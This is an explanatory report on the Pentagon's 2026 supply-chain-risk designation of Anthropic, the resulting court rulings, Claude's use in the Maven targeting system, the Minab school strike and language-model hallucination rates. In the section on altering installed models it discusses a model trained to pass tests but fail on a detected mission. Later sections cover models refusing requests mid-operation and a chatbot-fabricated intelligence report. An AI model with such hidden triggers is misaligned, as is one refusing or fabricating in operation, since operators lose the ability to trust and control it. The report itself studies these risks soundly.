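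Other agencies acted before the paperwork was ready. Within hours of President Trump's post on 27 February, the General Services Administration was removing Claude from its AI service for federal employees. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", and the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that the agency was dropping the company's products too.

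Hegseth's post banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but the ban had no legal basis. The government's lawyers eventually conceded this, arguing that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote because he lacked the power to order it. But Hegseth never withdrew the post, and at a hearing in March the lawyers had refused to agree to a court order against it.

### Could Anthropic alter or disable an installed model?

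Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt the military had crossed its red lines. The Pentagon would then, he wrote, be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He did not explain how the company would reach a model on an isolated network. In a sworn declaration of 17 March, he still called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

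Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and from Ramasamy, its head of public-sector business. They said that an installed model does not change or degrade on its own, and that Anthropic cannot open it, alter it, shut it down or read what users type. Each new version is a separately trained model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers first test on prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

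The government offered no evidence against any of this. On 24 March, a week after his first declaration, Michael filed another in which he dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government said in a later filing that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". Lin treated the original claim as conceded and called it "entirely unfounded".

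The claim about new versions is harder to dismiss. In principle, a developer could train a model to pass the Pentagon's tests but fail when it detects a certain kind of mission. No test can cover every situation, and nobody can yet reliably predict a large model's behavior by inspecting its internals. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, and that the government had not shown that its existing tests were inadequate. The government also did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic software it already had found any tampering.

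Any AI supplier could hide something in a model, though, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'. Its case therefore depended on whether it had reason to trust Anthropic less. It pointed to the company's public criticism, its contract terms, prompts that the commercial version of Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an employee's question about the Venezuela raid. This is weak evidence that a company would secretly sabotage its own product in wartime. The government did not identify any attempt or plan by Anthropic to interfere with operations.

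The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued that a supplier can endanger operations without intending sabotage, because it can withhold or alter technology the military needs. This is a better argument, since Anthropic controls whether the Pentagon gets the next version of Claude. But the Pentagon could have dealt with an unreliable supplier by ending the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another. The government replied that ending the contract would not have kept Claude out of other contractors' products. Lin noted that Michael never mentioned that problem in his memo, and that ordinary procurement rules already seemed to have ways to handle it.

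### The California case

On 26 March, Lin, a Biden appointee, temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the ruling in Washington.

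In her final ruling in August, Lin decided the case without a trial because she found no material facts in dispute. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had been publicly discussing how far the government should go in using frontier AI, which is a matter of public concern.

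She had unusually direct evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in the post that announced its punishment. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for years without recording any supply-chain concern, and had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance while those restrictions were in force.

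The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same measures even if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. This was the most contestable part of the case. Hegseth first threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied the threat to the contract terms, which looks like pressure over a contract. Lin answered that the dispute had been in the news since January, and that nobody in the record had raised a supply-chain risk before then.

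She also relied on a court filing in which the government said it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had signed. But Hegseth had told the company on 24 February that it could avoid punishment by signing, so the filing may be better evidence that the government's lawyers were changing their arguments than of what Hegseth wanted in February.

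The breadth of the measures is more persuasive. Barring a housing regulator from using Claude, or a contractor from using it in its civilian business, does nothing to protect a military network. The government also kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and in April it was discussing working with the company on Mythos. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. At the hearing, a government lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

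Lin ruled for Anthropic on two other main grounds, one of which was due process. The government had publicly labeled an American company a security threat and cut it off from federal work without first telling it why or letting it respond. Lin thought a warning would have mattered, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. She relied on *Hesai*, in which the D.C. Circuit had held nine days earlier that the Pentagon had to give a Chinese technology company that kind of notice before listing it as a "Chinese military company".

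The other ground was section 3252 itself. Lin read it as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms", so a company that openly refuses a clause is not an "adversary" trying to subvert a system. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who held a different post, wrote it.

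Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, finding the argument too thin. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken no part in the ban or had taken only interim steps, and stressed that the Pentagon could still choose its own AI supplier. She refused the government's request to delay the permanent injunction for seven days.

### The case in Washington

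Under the 2018 act, challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed there on 9 March and asked the court on 11 March to suspend the section 4713 designation during the case.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" while the case continued, but did not decide whether the designation was lawful. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a conflict. Anthropic had put its possible losses at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The court agreed to hear the case quickly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain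 Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduced much of the order.

At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, seemed to think that unpredictable technology and distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the blacklisting. Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from 149 former judges and another from employees of OpenAI and Google. AFPI filed the only one supporting the government.

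The same three judges decided the case on 25 September, and Katsas wrote the opinion for himself and Rao. He held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems, by its own staff or by contractors, was the kind of security risk the statute covers (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In his view, Hegseth was responsible for weighing the dangers of a new technology and had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution.

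The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and not from its speech (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The timing of Hegseth's first threat supports this view, but the insults in his post and Michael's complaints about the press count against it.

Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to a Reuters story carried by Defense News. If he meant that Anthropic could switch Claude off from outside, this conflicts with evidence the government did not challenge in California. His concern makes more sense if he meant that Claude might refuse a request because of its training. But the two contract restrictions had no technical effect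 on the model, and other companies' models also refuse requests, with GPT-5.2 doing so more often than Claude.

Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The definition's wording probably explains part of why the two courts differed. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", whereas section 4713 covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. A judge who reads "manipulate" broadly can apply it to a supplier that shapes a model according to its own principles, even if the supplier means no harm. But the word appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests that it requires bad intent.

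Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had joined a brief for Anthropic, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. That concern is reasonable, because every AI developer trains its values into its models, and a broad reading could therefore apply to any developer that has a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

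On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and with Lin's decision. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's warning that American businesses would risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

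### What Anthropic may do now

The two rulings can both remain in force because they concern different orders. Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation, and the D.C. Circuit did not review Trump's order or the section 3252 designation. But the courts disagree on the Constitution, since Lin found retaliation and a denial of due process in conduct that the D.C. Circuit majority considered lawful. Neither decision binds the other court. The Ninth Circuit could side with either one, and it no longer has the D.C. Circuit's ruling to wait for. If the two appeals courts disagreed, the Supreme Court would be more likely to take the case.

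| What Anthropic might want to do | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| Supply Claude to the Pentagon, directly or as a subcontractor | Barred under section 4713 |
| Sell to other federal agencies | Allowed, because Lin blocked Trump's ban; agencies can still prefer another supplier |
| Sell to a military contractor for its civilian business | Allowed, because Lin struck down Hegseth's ban |
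| Sell to a contractor that uses Claude as a tool in Pentagon work | Unclear |

The last case matters to many software companies. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department assured the California court that a contractor with a general license could use Claude to write software for a national security system without breaching the section 3252 designation. But the Pentagon remained free to forbid this by other means, and the assurance did not cover the surviving designation, under section 4713. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer had told staff to write the prohibition into all defense contracts. A cautious contractor would probably get written permission before using Claude this way.

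Morse thought in November that the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear the case, because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. Even if the court agreed to rehear the case, the designation would normally stay in effect in the meantime. A final victory for Anthropic would remove the legal bar, but the Pentagon has already replaced Claude and would not have to buy it again.

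By early December no decision on the rehearing request, and no further ruling in California, had come to light.

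## What has the military used these models for in classified work?

The best-documented classified use of a frontier model is in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and targeting software, which was using Claude when the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. A language model in Maven can search documents, look for patterns and propose plans, but accounts differ on whether Claude proposed targets. On the first day of the war, American missiles killed at least 157 people at a school in the city of Minab. Maven reportedly recommended the site, but it is not publicly known whether a language model played any part. The military also reportedly used Claude in the January raid on Venezuela, though Claude's role in the raid is not public.

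### What Maven does without a language model

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its troops. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the project covers several lines of work, including image-recognition models, while the Maven Smart System is the platform where users see the results. People call both "Maven", so it can be hard to tell which one a news report means.

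Maven puts data from many sources on a single map. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. The platform can take in drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents, and it shows where friendly forces and civilians are. Analysts used to move between unconnected systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, said they spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it.

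Image-recognition models, the older kind of AI in the system, then search the pictures. Developers train them for narrow tasks, such as finding vehicles in drone video, and Maven draws a yellow box around each possible target. They make different mistakes from language models, such as taking one object for another. The accuracy figures that news reports give for Maven, such as the roughly 60% that Air Force Times cited from Pentagon data published in 2024, measure image recognition, not language models.

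In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user then selects one of the boxed objects, and Maven lists the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user picks a weapon, orders the strike and watches the result on a sensor feed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take "about eight or nine systems".

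None of these steps requires a language model, and Maven was already fast before Claude was added. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting team from the Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Claude became available on Palantir's classified system only in November 2024, so it can explain little or none of that gain. The corps was also trying out Scale AI's language model in those years, which may have helped.

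### What a language model adds

Palantir connects language models to Maven through its AI Platform. According to internal Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, Maven Threads lets users work with documents they upload, Maven Agent Studio gives them assistants that can use their organization's information, and Maven Logic lets them build functions around a language model without writing code. Another tool has a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Sharing intelligence involves slow legal paperwork, so some of the models' work on classified networks is clerical.

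Other uses are closer to combat. Until 2025, Sean Batir was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. He told the journalist Katrina Manson that a language model can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image-recognition software. For example, if the software found a truck beside a warehouse on forty days, a language model could detect that the truck always arrived the night before a missile launch. Batir said the models can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible responses.

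Palantir showed a version of this in a 2023 demonstration. An analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions in ordinary English, and the assistant returned information and suggested courses of action. The analyst then used the same screen to move parts of the plan forward. The scenario was fictional and the features were still planned, so the demonstration is better evidence of what Palantir wanted to build than of what soldiers have. In a March 2026 blog post, Palantir described a working link of this kind, in which an assistant received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

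Put together, these descriptions suggest the following division of work:

| Step | Other software | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather intelligence | Combines the feeds on one map | Searches documents and answers questions about them | Decides what to ask |
| Find possible targets | Labels objects in images | Looks for patterns across many detections | Checks the labels |
| Plan a strike | Ranks the available weapons | Can propose courses of action | Compares the options and chooses |
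| Strike | Passes on the order | No publicly described role | Orders the strike |

Sources disagree about how much the language model matters. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) called Claude an add-on, because Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage predate large language models. Citing Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, it added that Claude mainly helped the other parts of Maven work together and did not directly recommend targets.

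The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. That probably confuses Claude with Maven as a whole, and suggested targets with bombed ones, since CSIS says Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. But organizing information is hard to separate from recommending targets. If an officer asks a model which ten sites in a long list are most urgent, the answer is a set of recommendations, even if the software's designers call it something else.

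Claude may also have helped write parts of Maven. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters in early March that Maven used prompts and workflows "built using Anthropic's Claude code", according to two people. That phrase could refer to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, or to code written for Claude. One of the sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software when it replaced Claude. Neither the government nor its contractors have said publicly whether AI agents write Maven's software.

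### Where a person approves

Planning a military strike normally involves many people. In the process Defense One describes, a commander first asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to weapons, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners turn the database into a war plan. Operations staff then write the orders for individual units. Maven shortens several of these steps. Its users are supposed to check the software's labels before anyone relies on them.

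The final approval can be very brief. A Palantir representative gave Janes, a defense publisher, an example in which the company's platform sent a target straight to an aircraft's computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. The example described Palantir's platform in general, not a known American use of Claude. But it shows that a person can control the final act while software does most of the work leading up to it. How well that person can judge the target then depends on who checked the earlier steps.

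### The raid on Venezuela

The first operation publicly linked to Claude was the capture of Nicolás Maduro in early January 2026. Defense One summarized reports that Pentagon leaders used Anthropic's tools, including Claude, to plan the mission. CSIS says the military used an "unspecified Palantir system", which may not have been Maven.

The military probably used Claude somewhere in the operation. Michael accepted in an internal memo that the company's terms permitted the use Anthropic had asked Palantir about, and he would have had little reason to write that if the use had never happened.

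Hardly anything is known about what Claude did in the raid. Planning a raid involves reading intelligence on guards and buildings, comparing routes and drafting schedules, and a language model could help with any of these. Claude could also have done something minor, such as summarizing weather reports. The raid shows that Claude was used in planning a live operation, but it is not evidence that Claude chose anyone to attack or improved the result.

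### The war with Iran

The evidence is much better for Iran. According to *The Intercept*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that Central Command had used Anthropic's Claude in the bombing, including for "target identification". *The Intercept* noted that this was despite Hegseth's ban, but the military was not necessarily defying anyone, because Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out and the war began a day after his order.

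*The Washington Post*, as quoted by Defense One, wrote that AI tools were helping to "gather intelligence, pick targets, plan bombing missions and assess battle damage". OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* summarized a report in which three people familiar with Maven said it provided targeting in real time and ranked targets by priority.

Officials have confirmed part of this on the record. On 12 March, Stanley told a Palantir conference that Maven had combined radar, satellite, drone and communications data into a single picture of the battlefield, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. He said it also found the unit best placed to hit each target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the weapons to use. Maven's ranking software seems to have matched units to targets. Claude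 is more likely to have generated the courses of action, since Palantir has demonstrated that task with a language model.

Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven had moved off Anthropic's models, which also confirms that it once used them. Claude's presence in Maven is therefore well established, but the evidence that it helped identify targets still comes from anonymous sources. "Target identification" could mean finding a launcher that nobody had noticed or compiling files on a building already on a list.

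Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said AI let his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military target. *The New York Times* and other outlets reported visible destruction at civilian sites, and critics blamed some of it on overreliance on AI.

### The drone-swarm contest

In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was taking part in a Pentagon contest for drone swarms, which are groups of drones that work together under one operator. OpenAI's model would turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions for other software.

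This is the weakest of the three reports as evidence of classified use, because companies enter such contests to show what they could build. It is unclear whether any of the work was on a classified network or whether troops have used the result. The model's reported job, turning speech into instructions, is also narrower than flying the drones or choosing what they attack, but it still involves some interpretation. If a commander says "clear the ridge", the model's interpretation determines whether the instruction is to search the ridge or to attack whoever is there, unless the system asks the commander to confirm.

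### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and a pharmacy next to it. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed and has identified all of them by name. It lists 123 children aged 13 or younger. Most of the others were teachers, and several were parents. The school had announced it was closing because the war had started, but many families had half an hour or less to collect their children. A teacher who survived said the second missile struck less than a minute after the first.

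Early reports gave 168 or 175 deaths, and some articles still use those figures. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, close to Airwars's count.

Within two weeks, a preliminary American inquiry concluded that the United States had carried out the attack, according to two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). President Trump had tried to claim otherwise. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, an official told the Associated Press (2026).

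In September a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Keaten, 2026) quotes the offense as launching indiscriminate attacks that harm civilians, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes it as "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The two phrases may come from different parts of the findings, because the mission also accused the United States over a strike the same day in Lamerd, for which Central Command denies responsibility. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

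#### What went wrong

The accounts agree that the military's records were out of date. The school building had once belonged to a neighboring base of the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces, but was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings years before the attack, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). Some intelligence analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, likewise described an analyst's note that others missed and systems that did not exchange information.

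Officers at Central Command then used the old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the coordinates for the strike, according to a preliminary finding that *The New York Times* reported in March, as relayed by Futurism. Officials told the newspaper that the bombing was ultimately a "human error", whatever the investigation found about AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the early speculation about AI wrong.

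Bloomberg reported in September that software had played a larger role, citing people who took part in the Pentagon's internal review. According to a summary by EconoTimes, they said Maven had recommended the school as a first-day target because the records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guards facility. They also said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and changes to the specialists' role.

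The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People failed to update a record, software passed the mistake into a list of recommended targets, and people approved the list without catching it. Semafor's sources were probably right that AI did not create the original error. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, it was too early in March to rule out AI as a contributing cause. All of these sources are anonymous. Officials involved in the targeting may have reasons to blame the software, and those who bought it may prefer to blame people.

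#### Did a language model play a part?

Maven's ordinary software may have copied the mislabeled database entry onto a target list without using a language model. Or Claude may have summarized or ranked the records and repeated the wrong label, since it would have had no independent way to check what was at the site. It is also possible that nobody used a language model where it might have helped. The analyst's warning was apparently a written note, which a model could have found if someone had given it access to the right files and asked about the site.

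The published evidence does not show which of these is right. The summaries of Bloomberg's report name Maven but no language model. *The New York Times* noted that Claude worked with Maven to "identify points of interest", but that describes Claude's general role, not what it did with this target. It also reported that the military was investigating whether AI models were to blame. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) reported that when reporters asked about AI's role in March, Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation.

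In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a date for releasing the findings. Bloomberg reported two days later that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. His assessment fits Bloomberg's description of Maven as informing a human process. No findings were known to have been published by early December.

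When asked whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, Amodei said he did not know. Such use would probably not have broken either of the two limits he defended in the contract talks, because the strike was abroad and did not involve surveillance of Americans, and a weapon is not fully autonomous if people approve its target. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over those limits, but they would have done little to prevent this kind of mistake.

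### Who can see what the models did

Anthropic could not have checked for itself, because it could not see what users asked Claude on classified networks. Palantir, which runs the platform, probably knows more, but secrecy rules limit what its staff can say. The Pentagon is best placed to reconstruct what happened, provided it kept records of what each part of Maven contributed, but it is unclear whether it did.

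Reporters have to rely on people who saw part of the process. Someone at a Maven screen may not know whether a suggestion came from a language model, image recognition or a simple database search, and may call all of it "AI" or "Claude". This is a reason for caution even when a report has several sources.

The redacted contracts that The Intercept obtained do not show outsiders everything the Pentagon has asked the companies to build, let alone how it uses the results. OpenAI's cleared employees may be able to watch some of the work that ChatGPT now does in Maven, but they would not be free to describe classified operations publicly.

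## Could a model's invented facts get people killed?

Yes, and in the spring of 2026 one apparently almost did. An analyst based an intelligence report on a chatbot's false answer, and the US military was preparing to board a Chinese ship before anyone found the mistake. No one has publicly traced a death to a language model's false statement, though it is still unclear whether a model played any part in the Minab school strike. The danger depends on how often models make things up, which varies greatly from model to model, and on how often people notice, which researchers have barely measured in military settings.

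### The researchers behind the warning

The February 2026 Reuters story, as carried by The Jerusalem Post, attributed its warning about deadly errors in classified work to unnamed "AI researchers".

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes the same argument under her own name. Before joining OpenAI, she worked on safety in nuclear defense and aviation, where engineers have to show that a system is reliable before anyone depends on it. "AI outputs are not facts; they're predictions," she told Gizmodo, in remarks reproduced in the institute's *The Destruction in Gaza*. She considers invention inherent to language models and expects them to do badly in situations unlike their training data, which are constant in war. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she added that targeting systems link several kinds of AI, so errors in one can carry into the next.

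Khlaaf also uses this argument against Anthropic's position that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. If so, she replies, they are also too unreliable to recommend targets to a person, who will often approve the recommendation without checking it. Whether she is right depends on how many of the model's errors reviewers catch. A model unfit to act alone could still be a useful adviser if reviewers catch nearly all of them, but if they approve almost everything, having a reviewer makes little practical difference.

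Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, argue in *Testing the Limits* (2026) that companies test their models in static, controlled conditions, which reveal little about how the models perform when officers have seconds to decide and a superior is waiting. They want tests to cover the whole system in which a model is used, including the data, the screen, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work.

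### Why models make things up

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, using patterns from its training text to calculate how probable each possible next piece is and picking a likely one. It has no separate store of facts unless someone connects it to a database or a search tool. If a user asks for the capital of France, "Paris" gets nearly all the probability because the training text contained that answer many times. If the user asks who owned a certain warehouse in 2019, the training text may have contained nothing relevant. Some names will still be more probable than others, and the model can present one of them just as confidently as it does "Paris". Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls such models "inherently probabilistic".

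How developers train and grade models affects how often they invent facts. Many tests count only correct answers, so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that declines to answer. Training a model to do well on such tests encourages guessing. Developers can instead reward a model for declining when it is unsure, which is probably one reason some models guess much less than others.

Giving a model documents to work from reduces the problem but does not remove it. The model may still merge two people with similar names, drop the word "suspected", or fill a gap in a report with what such reports usually contain. It may also accurately summarize a document that is wrong, which can do the same damage as a hallucination. The outdated record behind the Minab strike was an error of this kind.

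A model's false answer is hard to spot because it reads like a true one. A colleague who is unsure may hesitate or say "I think", but a model often doesn't. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on AI advice, points out that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible, and cites research showing that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are mentally overloaded. Invented details also tend to be believable because the model picks what is likely. If it invents a ship's cargo, it will probably name something ships carry.

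### How often it happens

The most useful public comparison is AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the share of false answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it answered only partly or declined to answer. It is not the share of all answers that are false. In the fall of 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort it was 59%, the firm reported in November in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

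Suppose for simplicity that each model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, though this is not either model's actual score. Of the other 400 questions, the model with a 4% rate answers 16 falsely, and the model with a 59% rate answers 236 falsely. If both decline the rest, 2.6% of the first model's 616 answers are false. For the second model, 28% of its 836 answers are false, and nothing shows the user which ones.

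A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79%, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. An analyst might prefer the model with more correct answers if they can check every one, but might otherwise be safer with a model that often declines to answer.

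The models have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one, according to its *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, but it was measured after the questions changed, so the newer model is not necessarily worse.

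These results support only part of Khlaaf's argument. Some risk of inventing facts may be inherent in language models, but the rate clearly is not fixed. She has said that the models are often about 50% accurate, and in the Democracy Now! interview she put the accuracy and reliability of military AI at 30% to 60%. Those figures are too low for the best current models on general knowledge and closer to published figures for the older image-recognition software in Maven. Her argument depends on how accurate current language models are on military tasks, which neither comparison measures.

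AA-Omniscience can't fill that gap because it mainly tests what a model remembers, whereas an intelligence analyst usually gives the model documents to work from. Results for that kind of work vary just as widely:

- Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7% in October 2025 on a test by the company Vectara, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. Vectara asks models to summarize documents that it supplies.
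- AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases in tests by the European Broadcasting Union, according to Voronoi. The assistants had to find the news as well as describe it.

Both results are about a year old and involve earlier models. Intelligence work probably falls between the two tasks. The analyst supplies the reports, but they can be long and contradictory, and an enemy may have planted some of them.

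Developers also publish their own accuracy figures, but these can change, which is a reason to prefer tests by outsiders. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI revised some of the model's results after its launch.

### The Chinese ship

The clearest known case of a dangerous military error involving a chatbot happened during the war with Iran. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed it in September. A false intelligence report circulated across the US military, saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyze the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026).

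The military began planning to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed troops were getting ready to board and aircraft had taken off before officials stopped the operation, according to PCWPlus' *Kevésen múlott, hogy az AI hallucinációja háborúhoz vezessen*. Saying the incident "almost started a war" overstates the evidence. The crew might have resisted and China might have retaliated, but the boarding could also have ended with a search that found nothing and a diplomatic protest.

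The analyst had given the chatbot a document, so a low error rate on a memory test would have been little reassurance. The false claim also gained authority as it spread, because the analyst knew it came from a chatbot but officers elsewhere received it as an intelligence report.

Khlaaf described a similar error in her Democracy Now! interview, citing an Associated Press investigation. The Israeli military was using language models to translate intercepted Arabic, and a model confused a word like "payment" with "payload". The mistake put people on a target list, but someone caught the error.

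In both cases people found the error before anyone died, which shows that checks can work. But errors that people catch are more likely to become known. If nobody had stopped the boarding, investigators might still have found an empty hold and traced the error to the chatbot, but an airstrike may leave much less to examine.

### Experiments with models and with people

Few published experiments test language models on military decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used models as agents in multi-turn simulated conflicts and measured how often they chose civilian or dual-use targets. Every model broke the rule against choosing civilian targets, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

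The experiment tested the models' judgment rather than whether they made up facts, since a model can correctly identify a building and still choose to attack it. The models were also much older than those now on classified networks, and no officer reviewed their choices. The results are a good reason not to let such a model choose targets alone, but they provide little evidence of how a newer model would perform as an adviser.

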